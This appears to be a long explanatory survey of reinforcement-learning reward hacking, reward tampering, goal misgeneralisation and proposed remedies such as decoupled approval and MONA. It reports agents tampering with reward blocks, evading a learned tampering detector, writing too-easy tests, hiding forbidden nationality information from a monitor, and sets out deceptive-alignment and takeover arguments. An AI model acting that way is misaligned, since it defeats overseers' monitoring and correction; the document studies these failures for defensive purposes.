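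Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning itself encourages exploits. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and warns against drawing a general rule about model size from such comparisons. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), agents trained with automatically checked rewards were tested on programming problems harder than those used in training. They had cheated in up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they had learned something more general than one trick.

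Blocking the exact route an agent took to exploit a bug may not be enough. After one of Luo and colleagues' repairs, the recorded exploit no longer worked, but an agent could still reach the same solution another way. They therefore tested each repair by replaying the old exploit, checking that legitimate solutions still passed, and running new attempts. After the final repairs, no new attempt reached the protected information, though this covers only three case studies. In a 3D world, a designer could similarly fix the sensor bug, replay the old button presses, and then train again to see whether the agent finds a different bug.

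### Changing the reward itself

In *reward tampering*, the agent changes the process that produces the reward, rather than exploiting a weak test without altering it. *EvilGenie* includes a simple case in which one of three coding agents deleted the test file 3.4% of the time on one group of problems.

Most simulators can't show whether an agent would tamper with its reward, because they send the reward through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world without such a channel. A program stores the reward as the difference between the positions of two blocks, and the learning algorithm reads it from them. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one changes the next reading, and moving the other changes all later readings.

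The simulator also keeps the true reward, which the agent never sees, so the researchers can compare it with the reward the agent appeared to earn.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in this world with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An ordinary agent instead learned to tamper by moving the blocks, which it did in 78% of episodes. Its average true return was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent with a secure reward.

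Their solution changes both the kind of feedback and which action the feedback rates. The agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's rating $\delta(s, a)$ of how good action $a$ is in state $s$, including its long-term consequences. It tries to maximise only the approval for its next action, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0. This removes the reason to spend ten steps walking to a block to tamper later. But if the agent is already beside a block, pushing it can still raise the rating for that push.

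*Decoupled approval* removes this remaining incentive. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and the supervisor rates the other, $k$. The algorithm then reads

$$\tilde d = \delta(s, k) + c(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the agent carries out $a$, and $c(s')$ is the error that any tampering adds to the reading. The algorithm uses $\tilde d$ to make $k$ more or less likely. Since $c(s')$ depends on $a$ and not on $k$, it raises the readings for all the actions that the supervisor might rate by the same amount on average.

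Suppose the agent has two options and chooses each half of the time. Moving towards an apple has an approval of 1. Pushing a block has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the reading.

| Action rated | Reading if the agent carries out the rated action | Average reading with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the apple | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Push the block | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the middle column, pushing the block looks much better. With decoupling, the agent still pushes the block in half of the cases, but this adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Moving towards the apple is still rated 1 higher, which is the true difference.

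These are the results from the apple task, with each type of approval combined with the same policy-gradient algorithm:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

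Replacing long-term reward with approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of the agent with a secure reward. That agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so it presumably bumped into them by accident. With a different algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling lowered the tampering rate from 26% to 12%.

The detector shows the risk of relying on a learned monitor. It caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it, but an agent that had done so learned to alternate between the blocks and move each one a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

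Decoupled approval has two serious limits. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor rates, and it fails if the agent can change the supervisor's opinion of particular actions. The supervisor must also know which action is best in the long run. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards. A designer who chose a sparse reward because nobody knows the best route to the goal can't supply such ratings.

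For a long task in a simulator, the simplest protection is to calculate the reward on a separate system that the agent can't reach. The designer can store a second copy of the reward there and compare it with the reward that the learning algorithm receives. Kumar and colleagues also suggest using REALab as a unit test, trying out a type of agent there before using it where tampering is possible.

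### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the test is accurate and nobody has altered the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional game of running and jumping past monsters and other obstacles. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

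The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The layout of the levels had varied throughout training, so the agent could handle new levels, but the coin had always been at the end.

This failure is hard to see from the success rate alone. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin was placed at random, but a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible instead. The agent's score hardly changed, so it must have been hitting most of its coins by accident.

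The agent may not have learned exactly "reach the end of the level" either. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with an end wall it could pass through. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The policy and its value estimates had learned different substitutes for the coin.

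Shah and colleagues found another example in a 3D world. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes how DeepMind trained the agent alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

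Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent kept following the bot and losing reward, even though it could see its recent rewards and so had the information it needed to stop and explore for itself. Across 100 test worlds with five spheres each, the agent did far worse than one that acted at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a failure of skill, and the agent lost much less reward than it did by skilfully following the bot.

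A short time limit in training can cause the same problem. In a small grid world, another of their agents earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields gave no reward, but they destroyed monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it, and when the researchers let it run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples at that point. A designer who shortens episodes to make learning easier should therefore test the agent on full-length episodes.

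### Why a few rewarded events fit many goals

A sparse reward gives information about the goal only through the differences between episodes that earned it and episodes that didn't. Suppose an agent is rewarded for getting a coin, and the coin is at the right-hand end of every level. The goals "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" then all lead to the same rewards, so more training on those levels can't distinguish between them.

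Placing the coin randomly in a few training levels may not be enough either. If it were placed randomly in 1% of them, an agent that always runs right would still hit it in about 59% of those, so ignoring the coin would lower the agent's overall success rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. Training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

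Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may also be easier to learn because the agent reaches it more often. In one of their mazes, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent treated keys as a goal in themselves, going out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

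A dense reward would not necessarily have prevented these failures. In CoinRun, rewarding the agent for getting closer to the coin would also have rewarded it for moving right. Whether the agent learns the intended goal depends on how much the rewarded episodes vary. When the reward is sparse and the goal is difficult, the agent may have only a few successes to learn from, all in similar places.

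The network and the earlier training also affect which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross, then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

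Most of Brown and Young's agents had trained on two goals, one after the other. Preferences from the first goal often remained after training on the second, even when the two goal objects had nothing in common. When the objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new ones. This makes it more plausible that an agent trained to imitate people, or to collect tools, carries some of its old goals into a new task. But the experiment used small mazes, so it doesn't settle what happened with the iron sword.

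### Training that separates the goals

The most direct remedy is to vary whatever stayed the same during training. Langosco and colleagues found that putting CoinRun's coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues placed it at random within the last 20% of each level, and the agent then learned to find coins anywhere. The suggested remedy for the agent that followed the wrong bot is to train it with a wider range of partners.

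The amount of variation needed differs between tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to separate the goals in two tasks, but only 1% in a third. They also tested methods that automatically choose levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's actual return. An agent that runs to a corner and ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on those levels.

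In that cheese task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The best method worked in all three tasks even when that share was one in 100,000, but it needed a program that calculated the highest possible return for every level. Without that program, the methods used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level, and one of them then did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests.

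This weakness matters especially when rewards are sparse. If the agent has never succeeded on a level, its best return there is zero, so its estimated regret is too, even though it may be failing because it has the wrong goal. The methods also need a correct reward on the unusual levels, and they can't help if no available level distinguishes the goals.

Another remedy is to ask a person. Armstrong and colleagues' method used unrewarded recordings from the new levels to produce two possible rewards, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person chose between them by comparing two images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels. The researchers were testing their own proprietary product, and on only one game, but a single human answer clearly helped.

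Making the agent more capable does not by itself correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, a better model of the world may help it pursue that goal more effectively.

### A test plan

The designer can list what all the successful training episodes had in common, then change one item at a time. Suppose an agent has learned to build houses that suit their villages. In training, every village was on a plain and built mostly of oak, and the agent always worked beside a helper that built well.

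| What coincided in training | Test | Sign of a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the village and using oak | A sandstone village in the desert, with both materials available | The agent builds in oak |
| A good location and the starting point | Start the agent somewhere unsuitable | It builds where it stands |
| Good building and the helper's actions | A helper that damages houses | The agent copies the damage |
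| Finishing the house and the time limit | Twice as much time | The agent keeps building and spoils the result |

Each test should make accidental success unlikely. The 59% figure in CoinRun was hard to interpret because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. Placing the coin to the left of the starting point would distinguish the two goals much more clearly. If accidental success is unavoidable, the designer needs a baseline, such as a simple program that pursues the suspected wrong goal, or a version of the world with the real goal hidden.

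The designer should also check that the agent has the skill to pass the test. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new situation. They suggest checking whether the agent can do the task after a little extra training. If the agent can't place sandstone at all, the fact that it builds in oak shows very little about its goal.

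The rule that the final judge should play no part in training applies to written tests too. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) used the same condition for both the reward and the evaluation in simulation. In one task, the condition was that a cup had reached a height of 20 centimetres, so a robot that threw the cup into the air would have succeeded by both measures. *SOLE-R1* (2026) kept the two separate. A model that watched video gave the reward, while the evaluation used facts that neither the agent nor the model saw in training. However, the evaluation still counted an attempt as a success if it met the condition at any single moment, so it might also have passed the thrown cup.

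If the designer keeps using a separate judge to choose between versions of the agent, the judge is no longer separate from the selection process. After 50 versions, the winner may be the one that best exploits that judge. The designer can avoid this by using a second set of tests once, at the end.

People should also audit a sample of the rewarded episodes, as they would with a model judge. They should watch each episode in full, because the last frame may look the same whether or not the agent did the work. The sample must be random, because the highest-scoring episodes or those chosen for a demonstration may not be typical.

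The necessary sample size is easy to calculate. If a share $f$ of rewarded episodes are false successes, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones include none is $(1 - f)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one when $f$ is 5%, the designer needs

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

so 59 episodes are enough. The table gives the results for other rates.

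| False successes among rewarded episodes | Chance that a sample of 20 contains none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

*SOLE-R1* typically used 20 episodes for each evaluation in simulation and 10 on a real robot. That may be enough to track a rising success rate, but an audit of 20 episodes would miss a 5% rate of false successes more than a third of the time.

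The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every false success. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, the detected rate falls from 5% to 4% and the sample has to grow to 74. Luo and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 5 of 39 cases, so it makes sense for two people to watch the doubtful episodes.

If all 59 episodes are genuine, the designer can be 95% confident that the false rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. A low overall rate can also hide a serious problem with one task. If the agent trains on 20 equally common tasks and cheats every time on just one, the overall rate is only 5%. If every task has to work, the designer needs to check 59 rewarded episodes from each, and to check a new sample after any repair or further training.

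## The dispute over training agents on distant outcomes

Auditing rewarded episodes works only if a person watching one can tell whether the agent did the job. Reviewers can reasonably be expected to judge a house built in Minecraft, but an agent that works for months on a problem they can't solve may use methods that nobody can judge. Researchers disagree about whether to train such agents on distant outcomes. Supporters want agents to discover strategies that people would never have thought of, while critics think those strategies are the main danger.

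### The case for learning from outcomes

David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, support training agents on distant outcomes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that agents trained on human examples and ratings can't get far beyond what people already know, while agents that learn from their own experience can. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

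Silver and Sutton object to human ratings mainly because experts usually give them before anyone knows the result. If an expert doesn't see why a good experiment would work, the agent loses reward for proposing it. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened afterwards, such as an exam result or the strength of a new material. People can still supply these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

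They also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short episodes. A language tutor could then take steps towards fluency that bring no immediate benefit. The proposal is more about where rewards come from than how often they arrive, since they can be sparse, like an exam result, or dense, like a daily heart rate.

To let users steer such an agent, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal. They leave its form open. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum:

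$$r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

where each $x$ is a measurement and each $w$ is its weight. Suppose the goal is fitness, and the measurements are thousands of steps walked and hours of sleep. With both weights at 1, a day with 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 18, and a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 16. If the user complains of tiredness, the system could raise the weight on sleep to 3. The days then earn 30 and 32, so the agent starts to favour rest. The agent learns to maximise the reward, while a slower process adjusts the reward to satisfy the user.

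Silver and Sutton accept that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning unlike a person's may be harder to interpret. They think user feedback could often correct a bad reward before it does serious harm, but that this isn't guaranteed. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI that improves itself.

The evidence for their claim about new strategies is strong, but it comes mainly from games and mathematics, where the reward is exact. They only sketch the adjustable reward and report no experiment testing it. Silver has since founded a London laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the laboratory's system will have no pretraining.

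### Wrong goals that fit the reward

The agent that ran past the coin had learned a goal that merely coincided with the reward. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann ask which goals much more capable agents might learn in this way. They assume that, all else equal, an agent is more likely to learn a goal that is more consistently correlated with reward. Several unwanted goals could fit that description:

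- *Convincing people.* If supervisors sometimes reward answers because of their own false beliefs, an agent earns more by being convincing than by being truthful.
- *Controlling the feedback.* A goal such as "make the recorded reward high" fits every rewarded episode, even when the success test is correct.
- *Gathering resources.* Many tasks require resources, so training may reward an agent for acquiring them across a wide range of tasks.

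Ngo and colleagues are most concerned about goals that apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. They expect such goals to arise mostly through generalisation, as when a language model that learned to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. Training directly on long tasks, such as running a large organisation, could also produce them.

A long horizon might also protect a wrong goal from correction, through what is called *deceptive alignment*. Suppose training rewards action A, but the agent's goal favours action B. If the agent cares only about the present, it chooses B, loses reward, and training changes it. If it plans far ahead and can tell that it is in training, it may choose A so that training doesn't change its goal, then switch to B after its release.

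Parts of this argument have support. A theorem shows that, in many environments, the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move towards states useful for many goals. In a separate experiment, researchers trained language models to behave well in training and badly after release, using the date to tell the two apart. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. The experiment shows that deception can persist once a model has learned it, but not that a model would develop it from an ordinary reward.

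The argument also applies to human feedback, which Ngo and colleagues assume the agent learns from. Replacing measured outcomes with human approval would therefore still reward the agent for being convincing.

### The argument about long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in the journal *Science*, argue that developers should not build some of these agents at all. They are concerned with *long-term planning agents*, which are algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time. Michael Cohen explained the reasoning behind this view on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. It starts from five assumptions about an agent:

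1. It can form and test explanations of the world at least as well as people can.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out that it could get a high reward by interfering with the process that delivers the reward.
4. Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action would let it take control from people successfully.

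Cohen concludes that such an agent would probably take control, set its reward to the maximum, and then try to prevent anyone from interrupting it. Because the risk of interruption never reaches zero, the agent would always have a reason to use more energy to reduce it. He thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

A small calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at each step, and people switch it off with probability $q$ after each step. Its expected return is

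$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1 - q)}$$

With $q = 0.001$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the return is 91. Preventing shutdown would raise it to 100, an increase of only 10%. With the discount factor of 0.99997 suggested by the length of a diamond hunt, preventing shutdown would raise the return from 971 to 33,333. An agent whose episode ends when it finds the diamond has much less to gain from preventing shutdown, because it gets no reward afterwards.

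Cohen has proposed a design that uses this fact. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only its reward for the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It would therefore have no reason to influence the world outside. He acknowledges that such an agent would be inconvenient for some uses, because it couldn't interact quickly with the wider economy.

It is also difficult to test whether an agent would try to take control. Testers can't safely give a capable agent a real chance to do so, and if the agent notices that a chance is fake, it has a reason to behave well until it has passed the test.

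Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting. On the podcast, Cohen added that the law would need measurable substitutes for capability, that it would cover some harmless agents, and that governments should relax it once researchers can show that such agents are safe. *Position* (2025), a later paper, proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

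The conclusion depends heavily on the third and fifth assumptions. In the experiment with reward blocks, agents interfered with their reward, but the blocks were within reach and the agents could learn by trial and error. Cohen's agent would have to work out a takeover in advance and succeed at it. He does not say whether developers are likely to build an agent that satisfies all five assumptions.

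### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn from experience, but argues that adjusting the reward through user feedback would not make such AI safe.

He first objects to the measurements. An agent rewarded for steps recorded on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to help someone learn Spanish could gather money around the world in case it became useful, or bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

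Changing the weights doesn't solve this problem. In the fitness example, a recorded step earns the same reward whether it comes from walking or from shaking the tracker, whatever the weight, and a weight of zero removes the reward for walking. Byrnes imagines a system that combines 100 measurements. He calls the possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

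Silver and Sutton would reply that people can notice a problem and correct the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward or the environment, and try again. The fall in exploitation between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the SWE-Bench Pro comparison may be an example, although their tasks and software differed.

He expects this process to fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The disagreement is largely about whether people would notice the first serious mistake in time to correct it. User feedback could work if rewards go wrong gradually and visibly, but not if the first visible mistake is irreversible.

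Byrnes also predicts that a powerful agent of this kind would be indifferent to human welfare by default. He doesn't extend this to the language models of the time, because they got most of their behaviour from human writing. No experiment can yet test the prediction on the kind of agent he describes, and a list of ways to exploit particular rewards doesn't prove that every possible reward is dangerous.

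### A field of reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reward. He says a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook might spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet some rewards that seem sensible have a basic flaw. For example, a designer may want to penalise lying, but the program can penalise only the lies it detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

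Byrnes's charge that researchers neglect reward design is only partly fair, since potential-based shaping and reward machines are research on reward design. But they help designers express or reach goals they can already specify, while Byrnes wants a reward that makes an agent care about people.

Byrnes suggests looking for ideas in the human brain, whose rewards sometimes lead to compassion and respect for social norms. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien...* (2025), he calls one of these rewards *Approval Reward*. He thinks it depends on what a person thinks as well as what they do, but says this hypothesis needs more experimental data.

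An AI version would presumably have to read the agent's plans. An agent trained on those readings might learn to disguise its plans, just as the agent trained against a tampering detector learned to avoid setting it off.

### Which premises have evidence

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on outcomes can produce good strategies that experts missed | Shown in games with exact rewards |
| Agents exploit differences between the reward and the designer's intention | Shown many times, in games, robot simulations and software |
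| Agents learn goals that merely coincide with the reward in training | Shown in games and simple 3D worlds |
| Agents interfere with their reward when they can | Shown in a simulation built to allow it |
| The best policies tend to seek states that are useful for many goals | Proved for many environments and randomly chosen rewards |
| User feedback can correct a very capable agent's reward in time | Conjecture |
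| Training on long tasks produces goals that extend far beyond them | Conjecture |
| A sufficiently capable agent would take control to secure its reward | Conjecture, derived from assumptions about the agent |

The experiments support the critics' claim that outcome rewards can produce unwanted behaviour, but they don't show how likely that behaviour is to become catastrophic or impossible to correct.

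### MONA: optimise one step and let an overseer look ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

An ordinary agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest total of present and future rewards:

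$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the last step and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. A MONA agent instead chooses

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The sum over future rewards is gone. The overseer has to predict whether the action will help, without waiting to see what it leads to.

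This is close to the approval Uesato and colleagues used to prevent tampering, but without their decoupling, so the overseer can rate the action the agent actually takes. MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. If success at a later step can't reinforce an earlier one, training gives the agent no reason to set up the exploit.

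Suppose a programming agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. It earns up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for code that passes. In this invented example, easy tests are as correct as thorough ones but make it easier to earn the reward for the code:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Ordinary return | Reward MONA uses to choose the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
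| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests over thorough ones. MONA favours neither, so an agent that already writes thorough tests has no incentive to stop. An overseer who also rewarded thoroughness would give the agent a reason to prefer thorough tests.

### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, using the same rewards for both methods. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on those tests. The researchers trained ten models with each method.

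In the second task, the model reviewed loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than the same finances of a Welsh one, then used that tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance didn't change, and its score was about the best possible without knowing the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the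 ordinary agent still hid the nationality in its tone, so the monitor probably wasn't the cause of this behaviour.

The third task tested longer plans in a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole, where a camera would detect the block and end the episode. The agent could instead obstruct the camera and push in both blocks. Each block in the hole added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so before discounting, the exploit increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block as intended, but agents with long enough horizons learned to obstruct the camera.

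The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, unchanging model, the agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summary. It had no reason to help its future self, but it earned more reward by passing information to the other model.

MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Longer exploits are still possible too, since the agent may take the first step by accident or have learned the behaviour before training with MONA.

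### Can the agent see further than its overseer?

The drawback of MONA is that an agent may never learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see its value. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly, so Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

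The experiments with language models show little about how much performance MONA would lose, because it improved the code, and the extra score it missed on loans came from using forbidden information. The grid world shows the loss more directly. As the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, though, they found a horizon long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the exploit.

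Byrnes calls MONA "too limiting" because he expects AI with general human-level abilities to need long-term goals. One reply is that judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. The overseer only has to know whether the next action looks useful, not how to finish the task.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose an expert follows policy $\pi$, and approval is the return that the expert would expect after the agent's action:

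$$r^A(s_i, a) = \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s_{i+1})]$$

The agent then chooses the best next action, assuming that the expert will take over afterwards. In every state, its expected return is at least as high as the expert's. But the proof assumes that the overseer knows this value exactly, while a real overseer can only estimate it. The guarantee also covers only the reward, which may be wrong.

The overseer could get help from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. This extends the agent's foresight but can bring back the original problem. Traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the agent will earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was so useful.

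Another option is to count rewards over the next $M$ steps and use approval for what comes later. A larger $M$ usually makes the agent more capable, but also gives it more opportunity to learn an exploit. These replies weaken the objection when people can recognise a good step, but they help little on tasks where nobody can tell which steps are promising. The argument for sparse rewards is strongest for those same tasks.

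Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, but to consider MONA if even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developers didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### Who makes the long-term judgement

With MONA, the designer relies on an overseer to predict where each step will lead, rather than on a success test to evaluate everything the agent did to reach the goal, as with an outcome reward.

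The outcome reward is usually the better choice for a diamond hunt in a closed simulator. A program can count diamonds exactly, and a bad strategy wastes only computing time as long as the agent can't affect anything outside the game. An overseer could also approve each step, because people know how to find diamonds, but this would add little to the milestone rewards researchers already use.

The village house is harder because a judge who sees only the finished house may not notice that the agent took its materials from a neighbour's roof. An overseer who reviews the plan could object before the agent starts, but might also reject an unusual design that the villagers would have liked. The designer could use outcome rewards to teach short skills, such as gathering wood and building a wall, and ask a person to approve the overall plan. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no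 larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, so if a person can reliably judge a wall but not a village, the agent should optimise for one wall at a time.
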